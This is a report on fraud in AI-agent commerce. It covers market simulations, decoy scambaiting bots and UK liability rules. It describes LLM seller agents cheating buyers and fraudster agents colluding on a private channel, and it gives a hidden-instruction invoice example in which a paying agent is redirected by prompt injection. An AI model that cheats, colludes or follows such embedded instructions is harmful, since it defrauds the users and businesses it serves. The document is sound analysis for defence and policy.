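Inspection is less useful for a service such as a car repair, where the customer may not know even afterwards whether the work was necessary. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates this kind of market with GPT-5.1 agents as both buyers and sellers. Each of four buyers has a problem that is equally likely to be large or small, and four sellers can see which it is. A cheap treatment fixes only small problems, but a dishonest seller can give it to every buyer and charge for the expensive one.

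When buyers and sellers met only once and no rules applied, buyers almost always stayed away. The exception was when sellers were instructed to maximise both sides' total income, which led them to charge very little. A rule that required sellers to fix the problem brought every buyer into the market.

Over 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down and nearly all buyers started to buy even without that rule. But sellers whose instructions were to maximise their own income kept cheating, and so did sellers with no stated goal. (Instructions to care about the buyer removed most of the cheating, but a scammer wouldn't give them.)

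In half of these longer markets, buyers could recognise each seller and remember how the seller had treated them. There were no public ratings. The table shows the buyers' combined income, which would have been about $102 if they had never bought anything.

| Sellers' instructions | Buyers can't recognise sellers | Buyers can recognise sellers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise your own income | $160 | $55 |
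| No stated goal | $103 | $184 |

Being able to recognise a seller helped buyers in one case and hurt them in the other. The buyers mostly looked at prices and kept going back to cheap sellers who had cheated them. Even an accurate reputation can't restrain a seller if buyers ignore it. In earlier experiments with people, being able to build a reputation had more consistent benefits.

A buyer's agent can also lose money by telling the seller too much. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models bargain with each other over real products, from electronics to houses. Buyers had instructions to keep their budget secret unless they had to reveal it, but many revealed it as soon as the seller asked. Sellers then aimed for that amount even when it was above the list price, and some buyers accepted.

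The stronger models in the test, including o3 and both DeepSeek models, never paid more than the list price. But across all the models, buyers with more money bargained less, and the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the largest budget than at the smallest. The sellers didn't have to lie to get these prices, and a scammer could ask the same question. A user who gives the agent a lower limit doesn't have to rely on it not to reveal a higher one.

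### Ten fraudsters with a private channel

Ratings and recommendations are useful only if they come from people who don't work for the seller. With AI agents, one scammer can run ten accounts that praise each other, which costs less than hiring accomplices.

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) put 10 fraudster agents and 100 ordinary agents on a simulated social network. The fraudsters posted 28 kinds of scam, from fake investments to fake charities. They also commented on posts, then asked for money in private messages. In some runs they could also plan together on a private channel.

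The most successful fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-R1. They defrauded 41% of the ordinary agents with the private channel and 17% without it. The share of private conversations that ended in payment (q in the profit equation) was 60% with the channel and 35% without it. The fraudsters supported each other's posts in public, and several often wrote to the same target.

The ordinary agents ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, a fairly weak model from 2024, so 41% is a poor guide to how current agents would do. When the fraudsters ran on a different model, 11% of ordinary agents lost money if they used Qwen-2.5-32B, compared with 4% if they used a larger version and 1% if they used DeepSeek-V3. Fraudsters were also unrealistically common. The share of ordinary agents defrauded fell from 12% to 1.4% when there was one fraudster for every 50 ordinary agents instead of one for every ten.

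Ren and colleagues tried three defences against fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3.

| Defence | Ordinary agents defrauded | Private conversations that ended in payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15% | 46% |
| Warning labels on posts and chats | 10% | 50% |
| A monitor that bans suspicious accounts | 3% | 7% |
| All ordinary agents share alerts | 2% | 13% |

Warning labels reduced the number of victims but didn't make the private conversations less persuasive. The monitor caught about three quarters of the fraudsters without banning an ordinary agent. That is encouraging, but a test with 100 ordinary agents can't easily rule out a false alarm rate of 1%, which would get many honest users banned on a real platform. Sharing alerts worked almost as well when only half of the ordinary agents took part.

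Bans and alerts also depend on the fraudster keeping the same account. If a new one costs little, the fraudster can return under another name.

### A deposit on the truth

A warrant is a deposit that a seller stakes on a claim and forfeits if the claim proves false. Lei and colleagues tested warrants in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

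Sellers offer high-quality goods for $8 or low-quality goods for $3, and the platform fixes both prices. A high-quality item costs $4 to make and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality item costs $2 and is worth $4. A seller can advertise either kind as high-quality, and the buyer learns the actual quality only after paying. In half of the markets, sellers can back a high-quality claim with a warrant, which is an $8 deposit. A buyer who receives something worse can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit.

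| Sale at $8 | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine high-quality item | $4 | $4 |
| Low-quality item passed off as high-quality | $6 | −$4 |
| The same, with a warrant that the buyer challenges | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers successfully challenge a share p of false claims, a seller who cheats with a warrant earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars per item. When p is more than a quarter, this is less than the $4 an honest seller earns. A buyer who has received a fake gains $7 by challenging, so challenges should be common.

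This comparison is between single sales. But a fake costs half as much to make as a genuine item, and each seller could make nine fakes or four genuine items with its $18 budget for each round. If the deposits don't come out of that budget, nine fakes earn more than four genuine items until buyers challenge about 53% of the false claims.

A cheat can also sell fakes without a warrant and keep the whole $6, so warrants work only if buyers prefer them. If buyers reject every claim of high quality that lacks a warrant, honest sellers will offer one, since they get the deposit back, and cheats will have nobody to sell to. A user's agent could apply that rule to every purchase.

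Lei and colleagues ran each version of the market five times, with ten rounds per run. They also tried to put sellers under pressure, in one case with news of a price war. The table gives averages per run.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants | Price war, ratings only | Price war, ratings and warrants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 357 | 462 | 479 | 526 |
| Counterfeit sales | 45.8 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
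| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 | $1,449 | $1,530 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 | $1,351 | $1,450 |

Without the price war, warrants cut counterfeits from 13% of sales to 3% and nearly doubled buyers' gains. Honest sellers also benefited. The researchers cite an earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers in which warrants also reduced cheating. However, each version was run only five times, and the number of counterfeits varied widely between runs.

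The simulation also doesn't compare ratings and warrants fairly. Buyers had so much money that every listed item sold, whatever the seller's rating, so bad reviews didn't hurt sellers. A seller interested only in profit would have cheated every time. GPT-4o cheated in only 13% of sales, which must be due to the model itself, because the ratings gave it no reason to be honest. The result is better evidence of what warrants can do where ratings have no effect.

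During the ratings-only runs, the researchers also asked sellers what they would do in various situations. Every seller answered that it would switch to low quality if the current round were the last. Answers to a hypothetical question with two options are weaker evidence than the sellers' actual behavior, but their reasoning in the real final rounds also turned more towards cheating. This did not happen with warrants, since a seller can lose a deposit in the last round as easily as in the first.

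In the price war, warrants hardly reduced the number of counterfeits. The researchers suggest that pressure on profits makes honesty less attractive. However, the "price war" was only a message telling sellers that competitors had cut their prices, and the real prices stayed fixed. Even if they had fallen, honest and dishonest sellers would have lost the same amount per item, so the threshold of a quarter wouldn't have moved unless the price fell below $4, when honest sellers would lose money on every sale. There were also too few counterfeits in either version for five runs to show much. Under other kinds of pressure, warrants cut counterfeits from 7.4 to zero when platform fees rose and from 9.6 to 1.0 when sellers had an urgent debt.

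### Who decides whether a claim was false

TruthMarketTwin settles each challenge automatically, without a judge, because the program has access to the true quality of every item. A real marketplace has to decide whether a phone was "like new" when it left the seller, when either the seller or the buyer could be lying.

Suppose honest sellers wrongly lose their deposit on a share e of their sales, and cheats lose theirs on a share p. Honest sellers then earn an average of 4 − 8e per sale, and honesty pays better than cheating only when p − e is more than a quarter. If buyers challenged every sale, and the judge ruled against 60% of the cheats and 40% of the honest sellers, cheating would still pay better because the difference is only 20 percentage points.

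Dishonest buyers would have good reason to make false challenges. A challenge costs $1 and wins $8 if it succeeds, so false ones are profitable if the judge believes more than one in eight. A higher fee would discourage false challenges, but also some genuine ones. One solution is to charge only the loser. If a buyer who loses pays $8 and a buyer who wins pays nothing, false challenges are profitable only if they succeed more than half the time. A buyer with a genuine complaint would still gain on average by challenging, as long as the judge is usually right.

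In a small dispute, the deposit pays for little of a person's time. At $20 an hour, the $8 deposit covers 24 minutes. An AI judge would cost far less, and trading agents leave a complete written record of what they promised. But the record can't show what was in the parcel, and either side could plant a prompt injection in its evidence. Warrants are easiest to enforce for claims that an outsider can check, such as whether a courier delivered a parcel or whether a serial number belongs to a stolen phone.

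The deposit also has to stay locked until the buyer can discover the fraud. For a parcel, that may take two weeks. A seller with 500 sales a month and an $8 deposit on each would have about $2,000 tied up at any time, equal to half a month's revenue at TruthMarketTwin's price. Discovering that an investment is fake can take years, and few honest businesses could leave a deposit locked up for that long.

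### Starting again under a new name

A bad rating hurts a seller only if the seller keeps the account. In TruthMarketTwin, sellers could wipe their record by re-entering the market under a new identity. They did so about 11 times per run, or roughly once per seller. When the researchers described a seller with many bad reviews and asked what it would do, 63% of the answers were to re-enter under a new identity.

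A seller with bad reviews can buy a new identity, so the price of one limits how much reviews deter cheating. In this market, passing off a low-quality item earns $2 more than an honest sale. If a new identity costs $70, the low end of what scam compounds often pay, a seller profits only by cheating more than 35 times before bad reviews make the identity useless. If it costs $1, cheating once is enough to cover it. But a seller who takes $50 and sends nothing can cover even the $70 identity with two victims. Expensive identities therefore deter the sale of low-quality goods better than they deter outright theft.

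If buyers distrust everyone without a record, honest newcomers can still earn trust by posting a warrant, a refundable deposit that they would lose if they cheated and disappeared. Credentials that tie an agent to a verified person or company could also make it harder for a cheat to start again under a new identity.

Warrants are also harder than ratings for accomplices to undermine. Ten accomplices posing as customers can give a seller ten good reviews for little more than the marketplace's fees, but they can't stop a real customer who is sold a fake from claiming the deposit.

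### A deposit for a stranger's attention

Deposits can also work before any sale. In 2006, Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed an "attention bond" for unwanted email. To email you, a stranger must put down a small deposit, in an amount you set. After reading the message, you decide whether to keep the money or return it. They argued that in some cases this would be better than a perfect filter, because a sender could compensate you for reading a message that the filter would have blocked.

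Honest senders would lose little to deposits, whereas the computing puzzles that Laurie and Clayton examined take up everyone's time. In the text-message scam described at the start, when each conversation costs $2, the scammer earns $25,000 from 100,000 texts, or 25 cents per text. If half the recipients keep the deposit, a 50-cent deposit eliminates that profit. Most people wouldn't bother to claim 50 cents from a stranger, but a user's agent could do it automatically.

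An attention bond doesn't need a judge, because the recipient has the final say on whether to keep the money. That also limits the bond's size, since nobody would stake $2,000 on a stranger's goodwill. An agent that always kept the money would soon stop hearing from honest strangers. A warrant can be much larger, because the seller loses it only if the claim is false.

A small bond does little against scams that take large sums. If the average payment in the text-message scam were $20,000 instead of $2,000 and nothing else changed, the scammer would earn $2.77 per text. The 50-cent deposit would still reduce that by only 25 cents. Like expensive mule accounts, attention bonds would push scammers away from small thefts and towards people with more to lose.

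## Agents that pose as victims

Scambaiting means pretending to fall for a scam. Hobbyists have long done it by hand, and companies now run AI agents that do it in bulk. These agents are meant to waste effort that the scammer could have spent on a real person, and to find out where the scammer wants the money sent so that a bank can close the mule account. In the profit equation, wasted effort adds conversations that cost c and bring in nothing, while closed accounts make cashing out more expensive.

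An agent can't fully pursue both wasting a scammer's time and getting the scammer to reveal an account number. It should pretend to have lost its glasses and ask the scammer to repeat everything if the aim is to waste time, but sound ready to pay if the aim is to get the account number.

### What the operators report

The best-known decoy is Daisy, an AI "granny" that the British phone company O2 launched in November 2024. When a scammer calls, software transcribes the caller's words, a language model with a grandmother's personality writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out. According to Virgin Media O2, Daisy talked about knitting, gave out made-up bank details and kept many callers on the line for 40 minutes at a time. O2 built Daisy with an advertising agency, according to Decision Marketing's *AI 'granny scambaiter' Daisy joins O2 war on fraudsters*, and launched it as part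 of a publicity campaign to make customers more careful.

Daisy, Virgin Media O2's AI grandma, has had more than 1,000 conversations, the longest lasting about 40 minutes, according to CBS News' *AI grandma fights back against scammers*. A thousand 40-minute calls would take about 670 hours, or four months' work for one caller, and the real total must be lower. Virgin Media O2 now flags more than 70 million suspected scam and spam calls a month, according to ISPreview's *Virgin Media O2 Harness AI to Flag 1 Billion Suspected SCAM* (2026).

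Apate.ai, which grew out of Macquarie University in Sydney, works on a larger scale. In a pilot with the Australian phone company TPG, it diverted suspected scam calls to bots before they reached customers. *Apate.ai use case* (2025), published by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, reports that the pilot diverted more than 280,000 calls and wasted more than 100 days of scammers' time. The longest call lasted 54 minutes, but those totals give an average of about 31 seconds per call.

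According to the case study, the pilot also prevented an estimated $7.6 million in losses, or about $27 per call. Simply blocking the calls would presumably have prevented the same losses, so this figure doesn't measure what the conversations added.

Australian phone companies blocked more than 109 million scam calls in the first three months of 2026, according to the country's telecoms regulator (ACMA, 2026). If bots had answered all of these calls and kept each one going for 31 seconds, they would have occupied about 1,800 full-time callers. That is under 1% of the 300,000 or more people who OHCHR estimates work in scam compounds. This figure of 1,800 assumes that a person was on every call, but many scam calls start with a machine.

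The Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank) uses Apate.ai's bots mainly to gather intelligence. CommBank (2025) describes a network of phone numbers that exist only for scammers to find, with bots answering the calls and texts. By September 2026, the bank's bots had taken part in more than 350,000 exchanges with scammers, according to *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* (CommBank, 2026).

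Reverseau's *CBA AI Decoys Log 272,000 Conversations With Scammers* summarises a newspaper's visit to the bank. Six employees oversaw the software, which was holding 2,249 conversations at once on one afternoon. In one exchange, a scammer posing as Elon Musk offered Tesla shares and asked for bitcoin. The decoy kept him talking for 258 messages over 48 hours, until he gave it an Australian bank account number. The decoys produced 81 alerts for staff in one night.

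None of these companies has published how many accounts it got closed, or how much money that saved. CommBank (2026) says AI helped cut customers' fraud losses by more than 20% in the second half of 2025, but that figure covers all its uses of AI, not just the decoys.

### 2,638 attempts by email

*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) reports a five-month study of an email system that used ten invented identities to write to 2,638 addresses that had sent scam emails. ChatGPT drafted each reply and a human operator checked it. For the first 120 days, the operators sent the drafts unchanged. For the remaining 34 days, they could edit the drafts, and they left 69% unchanged.

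Just under half of the scammers (48.7%) replied. About half of the addresses that didn't reply no longer worked, so some attempts failed because the message was sent too late. Scammers revealed a mule account in 466 cases (17.7% of all attempts). This typically took eight messages and a little over three days, though one scammer took more than 120 days.

Roughly a third of the scammers who answered made a disclosure, which is about as precise as the evidence allows. The paper gives the rate as 31.7%, but 466 of the 1,285 who answered is 36%, and other passages put the number of successes at 509 and at only 33.

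The paper also doesn't report how many different accounts those disclosures revealed. If ten decoys get the same account number, the scammer still loses only one account. The operators passed what they learned to banks and the authorities, but there is no record of what happened next. The study isn't entirely independent either, since its lead author works for Cybera, a company in this field, and the platform's operators supplied the data under a confidentiality agreement.

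Human editing helped a little at most. Among scammers who answered, the disclosure rate was 34% with editing and 31% without. Disclosures took 3.8 days on average with editing and 8.9 days without, but the period with editing was much shorter, which may have left less time for slow disclosures.

The decoys often reused the same phrases, such as "let me know where to send the money", so a scammer could find them with a simple word filter, the kind that email providers once used against spam. ISPreview's *O2 UK Reveals First Insights from AI Granny* (2025) reports that scammers also began to recognise Daisy, which suggests that they were sharing information.

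Longer scams are harder for decoys. In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) describe their decoy system, CHATTERBOX, which engages scammers who build trust over weeks. They found that a decoy has to satisfy or evade a series of "milestones" in the scammer's routine. One example is a deposit on a fake investment platform, which a decoy can't make without handing the scammer real money. *Anansi* (2026), a system that contacts job scammers, gives each decoy a detailed personal and financial history and calls in a human when a reply might look artificial.

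### A game of suspicion

Scammers will look harder for decoys as decoys become more common. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* models this as a game. Three of its five authors also wrote the email study, which they used to guide the model's design.

A scammer talks to someone who is either a real victim or a decoy. If 30% of the people he meets are decoys, he starts out 70% sure that this one is real. Each turn gives him a signal, which is green if the person seems like a real victim, yellow if the turn is ambiguous and red if it is suspicious. After each signal he updates his belief by Bayes' rule, much as a naive Bayes spam filter does with each word.

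| Signal | How often real victims give it | How often decoys give it | Belief after one signal, starting from 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 70% | 20% | 89% |
| Yellow | 25% | 50% | 54% |
| Red | 5% | 30% | 28% |

The researchers chose these percentages themselves. They wanted each signal to be weak, so that the scammer would need several turns to decide, but a single red signal already takes him from fairly confident to fairly doubtful.

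The conversation has four stages: the scammer builds trust, introduces the story, requests payment, and discloses where to send it. The more he believes the victim is real, the faster the conversation moves. At 70% belief, he has an 82% chance of moving on from the trust-building stage in any given turn, compared with 35% at 28% belief. Stalling by the decoy halves the chance of getting from the request to the disclosure, so the model also includes the trade-off between wasting the scammer's time and getting an account number.

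Once the scammer shares account details, a decoy that asks about them has an 85% chance of getting something a bank can use, compared with 30% for one that doesn't ask. But asking also makes a red signal more likely.

| Event | Points for the scammer | Points for the decoy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A turn with a decoy | −5 | +3 |
| A turn with a real victim | 0 | – |
| The scammer gives up | −20 | 0 |
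| A real victim pays | +100 | – |
| A decoy captures an account | 0 | +150 |

The researchers calculated the best strategy for each side against the other, then simulated 2,000 conversations for each setting. When 30% of the targets were decoys, 22.9% of the decoys captured an account and 53.4% of the real victims paid.

Only two of the model's numbers, the cost of a turn with a decoy and the penalty for giving up, were tuned to match the disclosure rate, conversation length and abandonment seen in the email study. The chance that a conversation starts also came from that study. Most of the other numbers are assumptions, so the model is better at showing how its parts affect each other than at predicting real scams.

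### How many decoys make scamming unprofitable

In the 30% case, the scammer earned an average of 52.92 points from each real victim and lost 32.33 on each decoy. If those averages stayed the same, he would break even at a decoy share ρ where

**52.92 × (1 − ρ) = 32.33 × ρ**

This gives ρ = 52.92 ÷ 85.25, or 62%. When the researchers let the scammer adapt to each decoy share, he started losing money at a share between 55% and 60%.

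An adaptable scammer does not withstand more decoys than one with a fixed strategy, even though he could always stick to his old strategy. This is probably because suspicion itself lowers his score in this model. A scammer who expects many decoys starts every conversation with more doubt, which slows down conversations with real victims too, and he loses 20 points each time he gives up.

Well below the break-even point, decoys do little to protect the real people the scammer still reaches. About half of those people pay across most of the range of decoy shares. But the scammer gives up more often as decoys become more common, from under 1% of conversations when 5% of targets are decoys to 78% when 80% are, so each decoy has less chance to learn anything.

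| Share of decoys | Accounts captured per 1,000 conversations |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 39 |
| 45% | 81 |
| 80% | 28 |

A bank that wants account numbers would therefore aim for a lower share of decoys than a government that wants to drive scammers out of business.

The break-even share depends partly on the assumption that turns with real victims cost the scammer nothing, although somebody has to type those messages too. If a conversation with a real victim cost 20 points, the break-even share calculated from the fixed averages would be about 50% instead of 62%.

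The scammer also loses no points when a decoy captures his account. He loses 20 points if he gives up, so within a single conversation he has no reason to protect the account. If he lost 100 points for each captured account, as many as he gains from a victim's payment, the break-even share would fall to about 49%. But he would also be more careful about revealing accounts, so the decoys would capture fewer of them.

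### Does the race favour defenders?

The paper concludes that the defender gains when both sides improve at the same pace. It measures improvement with two parameters that run from 0 to 1. Detection makes the signals of real victims and decoys easier to tell apart, and mimicry makes a decoy's signals more like a real victim's. At a mimicry of 0.5, for example, a decoy's signals are halfway between the two columns in the table above, so it gives a red signal 17.5% of the time instead of 30%.

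If only the scammer improves, the share of decoys that capture an account falls from 22.9% to 2.4%. The paper's equal-pace results look much better for the defender:

| Mimicry | Detection | Scammer's points per conversation | Decoys that capture an account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 14.81 | 22.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 13.40 | 23.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 15.97 | 30.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 18.41 | 36.7% |

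(The scammer's points here aren't comparable with the averages in the break-even calculation, which give 28.03 for the same starting point. The two sets were evidently calculated differently, so only changes within one set mean anything.)

Mimicry and detection don't improve at an equal pace. After the starting point, mimicry is always ahead, by 0.15 at first and then by 0.25. Even equal values might not take equal effort to reach, because nobody knows how hard it is to raise either parameter by 0.1. The model also favors mimicry by design, since the scammer can't detect a perfect mimic, however good his detection is.

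A larger problem is that the claim is based on the number of accounts captured. In the last row, decoys capture far more accounts than at the start, but the scammer also earns 24% more. If only the defender improves, up to a mimicry of 0.75, more than half of the decoys capture an account and the scammer earns 35% more. The paper attributes his higher earnings to longer conversations that bring in more revenue per turn, but turns earn him nothing in this model. More likely, a scammer who can't recognise decoys gives up less often, so he incurs fewer penalties and loses fewer real victims.

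Higher earnings per conversation matter less if the scammer soon runs out of accounts. In the paper's simulated campaigns, the scammer has 50 mule accounts and the defender has 1,000 email identities, and neither can get more. An account becomes unusable as soon as a decoy captures it. All 16 campaigns ended because the scammer had no accounts left, which was nearly inevitable under these rules. A real scammer can buy more accounts, and a real bank needs time to confirm a report and act on it.

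Even with a fixed stock of accounts, the scammer earns much more when decoys make up a smaller share of his contacts. The researchers spread the same number of decoys over eight times as many contacts. The share of decoys that obtained an account number rose from 16.4% to 39.4%, because the scammer met so few of them that he stopped being careful. His earnings per conversation nearly doubled, from 27.3 to 51.8 points, and he held 3,934 conversations instead of 1,077 before his accounts ran out. In total, he earned about seven times as much. A company that judged its decoys by how often they obtained an account number would have wrongly concluded that the programme was working very well.

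A high capture rate can also mean that decoys mostly catch careless scammers. In the paper, persistent scammers, who rarely give up on anyone, lost an account to 33% of decoys, compared with 10% for cautious ones. Pushing for account details loses its advantage as scammers get better at detecting decoys. With no improvement in detection, decoys that pushed for details captured them 22.9% of the time, compared with 9.9% for decoys that waited for the scammer to bring them up. At a detection level of only 0.25, the two approaches did about equally well.

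### When the scammer's time is cheap

Wasting scammers' time works best on the phone, where a 40-minute call with Daisy costs the scammer 40 minutes of someone's wages. It works less well in text chats, because one person can hold many at once. The trafficked worker in the Associated Press investigation handled more than 100 conversations at once, so a decoy among them would have taken about 1% of his attention.

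An agent that poses as a victim wastes hardly any of a scammer's time if the scammer has an AI agent write the replies. At the prices in Squire's marketplace test, a scammer using the cheapest model could probably have written all of its replies in the 1,285 answered email exchanges for well under $100.

In the invented text-message scam at the start of this report, 1,000 real people responded and the scammer made a $7,000 profit when each conversation cost $20. Each decoy that answers adds the cost of one more conversation and the one-cent text that started it, so about 350 decoys would wipe out the profit. As conversations get cheaper, wasting the scammer's time quickly becomes less effective, because the scammer has more profit to lose and each decoy takes less of it.

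| What each decoy costs the scammer | Decoys needed per real respondent |
| --- | --- |
| A $20 conversation | 0.35 |
| A $2 conversation | 12 |
| A 2-cent conversation | 900 |
| A 2-cent conversation, plus a $100 account in 18% of cases | 1.5 |
| The same, but ten decoys get each account number before it is closed | 15 |

The last two rows use the disclosure rate from the email study and assume that every account a decoy reports gets closed. Exposing accounts still hurts a scammer whose conversations cost almost nothing, because replacing the accounts costs him as much as before. But the effect depends on how many different accounts the decoys find, and the operators don't publish that number.

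The simulated campaigns gave a similar result. When the cost of conversation fell to an eighth, the scammer stopped giving up on anyone, and the share of decoys that captured an account rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. He earned more per conversation but ran out of accounts sooner, so his total earnings hardly changed. If he could have bought more accounts, he would have made more money overall as long as they cost less than he earned with them.

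The break-even share of 55% to 60% in the game means 1.2 to 1.5 decoys for every real respondent. Scams that start with a mass text would require relatively few decoy numbers, because decoys always answer. If one real person in 100 replies, 1.4 decoy numbers for every 100 real ones would be enough to reach this share. A country with 30 million mobile numbers would need about 420,000 decoy numbers. That is far more than the "thousands" of bot profiles CommBank described in 2025, though phone companies could probably supply them if they worked together. At the same reply rate, reaching 900 decoys per real respondent would take nine decoy numbers for each real one.

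Scammers can also avoid new decoy numbers by working from leaked customer lists or by looking up a target online first. Decoys would then need believable histories, and on a dating site each would need a profile that passes the platform's checks for fake accounts. Diverting calls to bots, as TPG did, avoids this problem because the scammer has dialled a real customer's number. But the phone company has to recognise the call as a scam first, and give honest callers a quick way past the bot. In TPG's pilot, wrongly diverted calls were returned to the customer in under 20 seconds.

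When scammers advertise or send bulk email, decoys can contact them first. The email system did this by writing to known scam addresses, and a defender could send hundreds of decoys to the same scammer. But those decoys will tend to get the same account number, and if they all run on the same model, learning to recognise one may let the scammer recognise the rest.

A scammer who spots a decoy could give it an innocent person's account number instead of hanging up, so that the bank freezes the wrong account. Even a correct report may lead to a victim, because mules are often recruited through fake jobs or romance scams. Banks therefore have to check each report before acting on it, which gives the scammer more time to use the account.

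Decoys may become harder to spot as more real people let AI agents answer strangers for them. A scammer who drops every contact that sounds like a machine would then lose real targets too.

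## Who bears the loss when an agent pays a fraudster

Whoever bears the loss from a fraud has a reason to prevent the next one, even though reimbursing the victim takes nothing from the scammer. A company is more likely to spend money on payment holds, decoys and careful agents if it would otherwise have to pay for the fraud.

### The cheapest precaution

A principle in the economics of law, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is to place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the loss it prevents.

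Suppose small firms let AI agents pay their invoices, and fraudsters misdirect one payment in 2,000. If the average payment is £400, the expected loss is 20p per payment. The owner could prevent 90% of the fraud by reading every invoice, which takes 25p of their time. The bank could prevent half by holding payments to unfamiliar accounts, at an average cost of 5p per payment. The company that developed the agent could prevent 80% by making it verify any change of bank details, for 1p. (All these numbers are invented.)

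| Who bears the loss | What they do | Cost of precaution | Remaining loss | Total per payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Nothing, since checking costs 25p and saves 18p | 0p | 20p | 20p |
| Bank | Holds payments to unfamiliar accounts | 5p | 10p | 15p |
| Developer | Makes the agent verify changed details | 1p | 4p | 5p |

An owner who bears the loss could also look for a more careful agent, which would push developers to make their agents more careful. But the owner can't easily tell a careful agent from a careless one before something goes wrong, which is the "lemons" problem again.

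The usual objection to reimbursement is that people take less care when somebody else covers their losses, which economists call moral hazard. It may be fairly weak for a person being scammed, because someone who believes they are paying a real builder isn't thinking about reimbursement. It could be stronger with agents, because the user chooses the agent and sets its spending limits in advance, and has less reason to choose carefully if a bank will pay for the agent's mistakes.

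Agents also make it easier to fake a reimbursement claim. A dishonest owner could have an accomplice send an invoice with hidden instructions, let the agent pay it, and ask the bank for the money back. The agent's records would support the claim because the agent really was deceived.

British rules reduce moral hazard by letting banks deduct up to £100 from each claim and refuse claims from grossly negligent customers, with exceptions for vulnerable people. But a bank that deducts the full £100 pays nothing when a customer loses £35 to a fake delivery fee, so it has little financial reason to stop the small scams that AI makes more profitable.

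### An invoice with hidden text

An example from RUSI shows how poorly British law fits agents. A very small business uses an AI agent to pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money to that account. The owner never sees the instructions or approves the payment.

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must promptly refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise. A payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it, but the payer can consent to several payments in advance. If an owner tells an agent to pay invoices and the agent follows a fraudster's hidden instructions, the bank can argue that the owner authorised the payment. The owner can reply that permission to pay invoices didn't extend to obeying those instructions. RUSI notes that the rules don't settle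 this dispute.

Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, an analysis by a law firm, suggests splitting the question in two. The bank would check whether the user authorised the agent to act at all, and then whether this payment was within the limits the user set. The answer for a misdirected £900 invoice would depend on how the owner had worded the instructions:

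| What the owner authorised | Is the misdirected payment within it? |
| --- | --- |
| Invoices below £1,000 | Yes |
| Invoices below £1,000 from existing suppliers | Arguable, if the fraudster posed as one |
| The same, but only to the bank details on file | No |

Most owners won't think about this wording until they have lost money, so the default settings that a developer chooses could decide many disputes.

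General contract law doesn't settle who bears the loss either. Pinsent Masons explain that an AI system has no legal personality in English law. A contract it makes binds the user only if the system acted within the authority the user gave it (actual authority) or led the other side to believe it had (apparent authority).

The owner's other route is the mandatory reimbursement scheme that began in October 2024. It covers bank transfers by consumers, charities and very small businesses, including this one. But for a transfer to qualify, the fraudster must "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into making it. In the example, the fraudster manipulated software and never communicated with the owner. RUSI concludes that such a payment could fall outside both routes, because it is too authorised for the first and involves too little human action for the second.

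British criminal law addressed a similar problem in the Fraud Act 2006, under which a person can commit fraud by submitting a false statement to a machine, even if no human receives it. The reimbursement rules could adopt similar wording. Pinsent Masons expects that they will have to cover agents manipulated by prompt injections or misleading product listings.

These difficulties arise only when the software makes the payment. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* makes the same distinction between tools that help people decide and agents that complete the transaction. If ChatGPT recommends a fake shop and a person then pays it, the fraudster has deceived a person, and the ordinary rules apply.

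The British government is considering changes to its payment rules. The Treasury acknowledges that the 2017 regulations predate this kind of AI, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation*, and has asked for views on authentication, consent and liability. Its consultation closed on 6 October 2026, according to the law firm Freshfields. The *Payments Forward Plan* (2026), the official timetable for payments reform, schedules a response for the last quarter of the year. The FCA is also considering whether its rules need to change, according to Payment Expert (2026).

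### What happened when British banks had to pay

Under the reimbursement scheme, the bank that sends the money and the bank that receives it each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. The receiving bank is best placed to notice a mule account, and the split gives it a reason to look. But each bank has less incentive to prevent fraud than if it bore the whole loss. A £1 check by the sending bank that prevents £1.50 of fraud is worth making, but it saves that bank only 75p.

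The scheme returned more money to victims. The Payment Systems Regulator, which designed it, reported that banks returned just under 90% of eligible losses in its first months. Its effect on the amount of fraud is less clear. Authorised fraud losses in Britain rose by 19% in 2025, the scheme's first full year.

Carelessness among insured customers could cause such a rise, but it wouldn't explain why losses to scammers posing as the bank or the police fell, or why total losses also rose in Australia and the United States, which have no such scheme. The fall in impersonation scams is consistent with liability making banks work harder on the frauds they can stop, though many banks were already investing in this before they had to pay. An independent evaluation of the scheme, which Simmons & Simmons' *Payments View* (2026) lists among the summer's developments, should be a better guide than these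 national totals.

Extending the scheme to agents could expose banks to a much larger total of claims at once, because the £85,000 cap applies to each claim separately. If one hidden instruction worked on the agents of 1,000 firms and took £900 from each, the banks would owe up to £900,000 between them. Freshfields (2026) warns about the speed and scale at which agents can authorise payments, and suggests that banks agree by contract to share the risk with agent developers. Such a contract would also involve the developer, who in the invented example can prevent the fraud at the lowest cost.

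### Rules in other countries

Few countries make banks repay victims as widely as Britain does.

| Place | Who bears the loss when a customer is tricked into paying | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | The two banks, half each, up to £85,000 | In force since October 2024 |
| United States | Usually the customer | No general federal duty on banks to reimburse |
| European Union | The customer's bank, if the fraudster posed as that bank | Legislators agreed the main terms in November 2025 |
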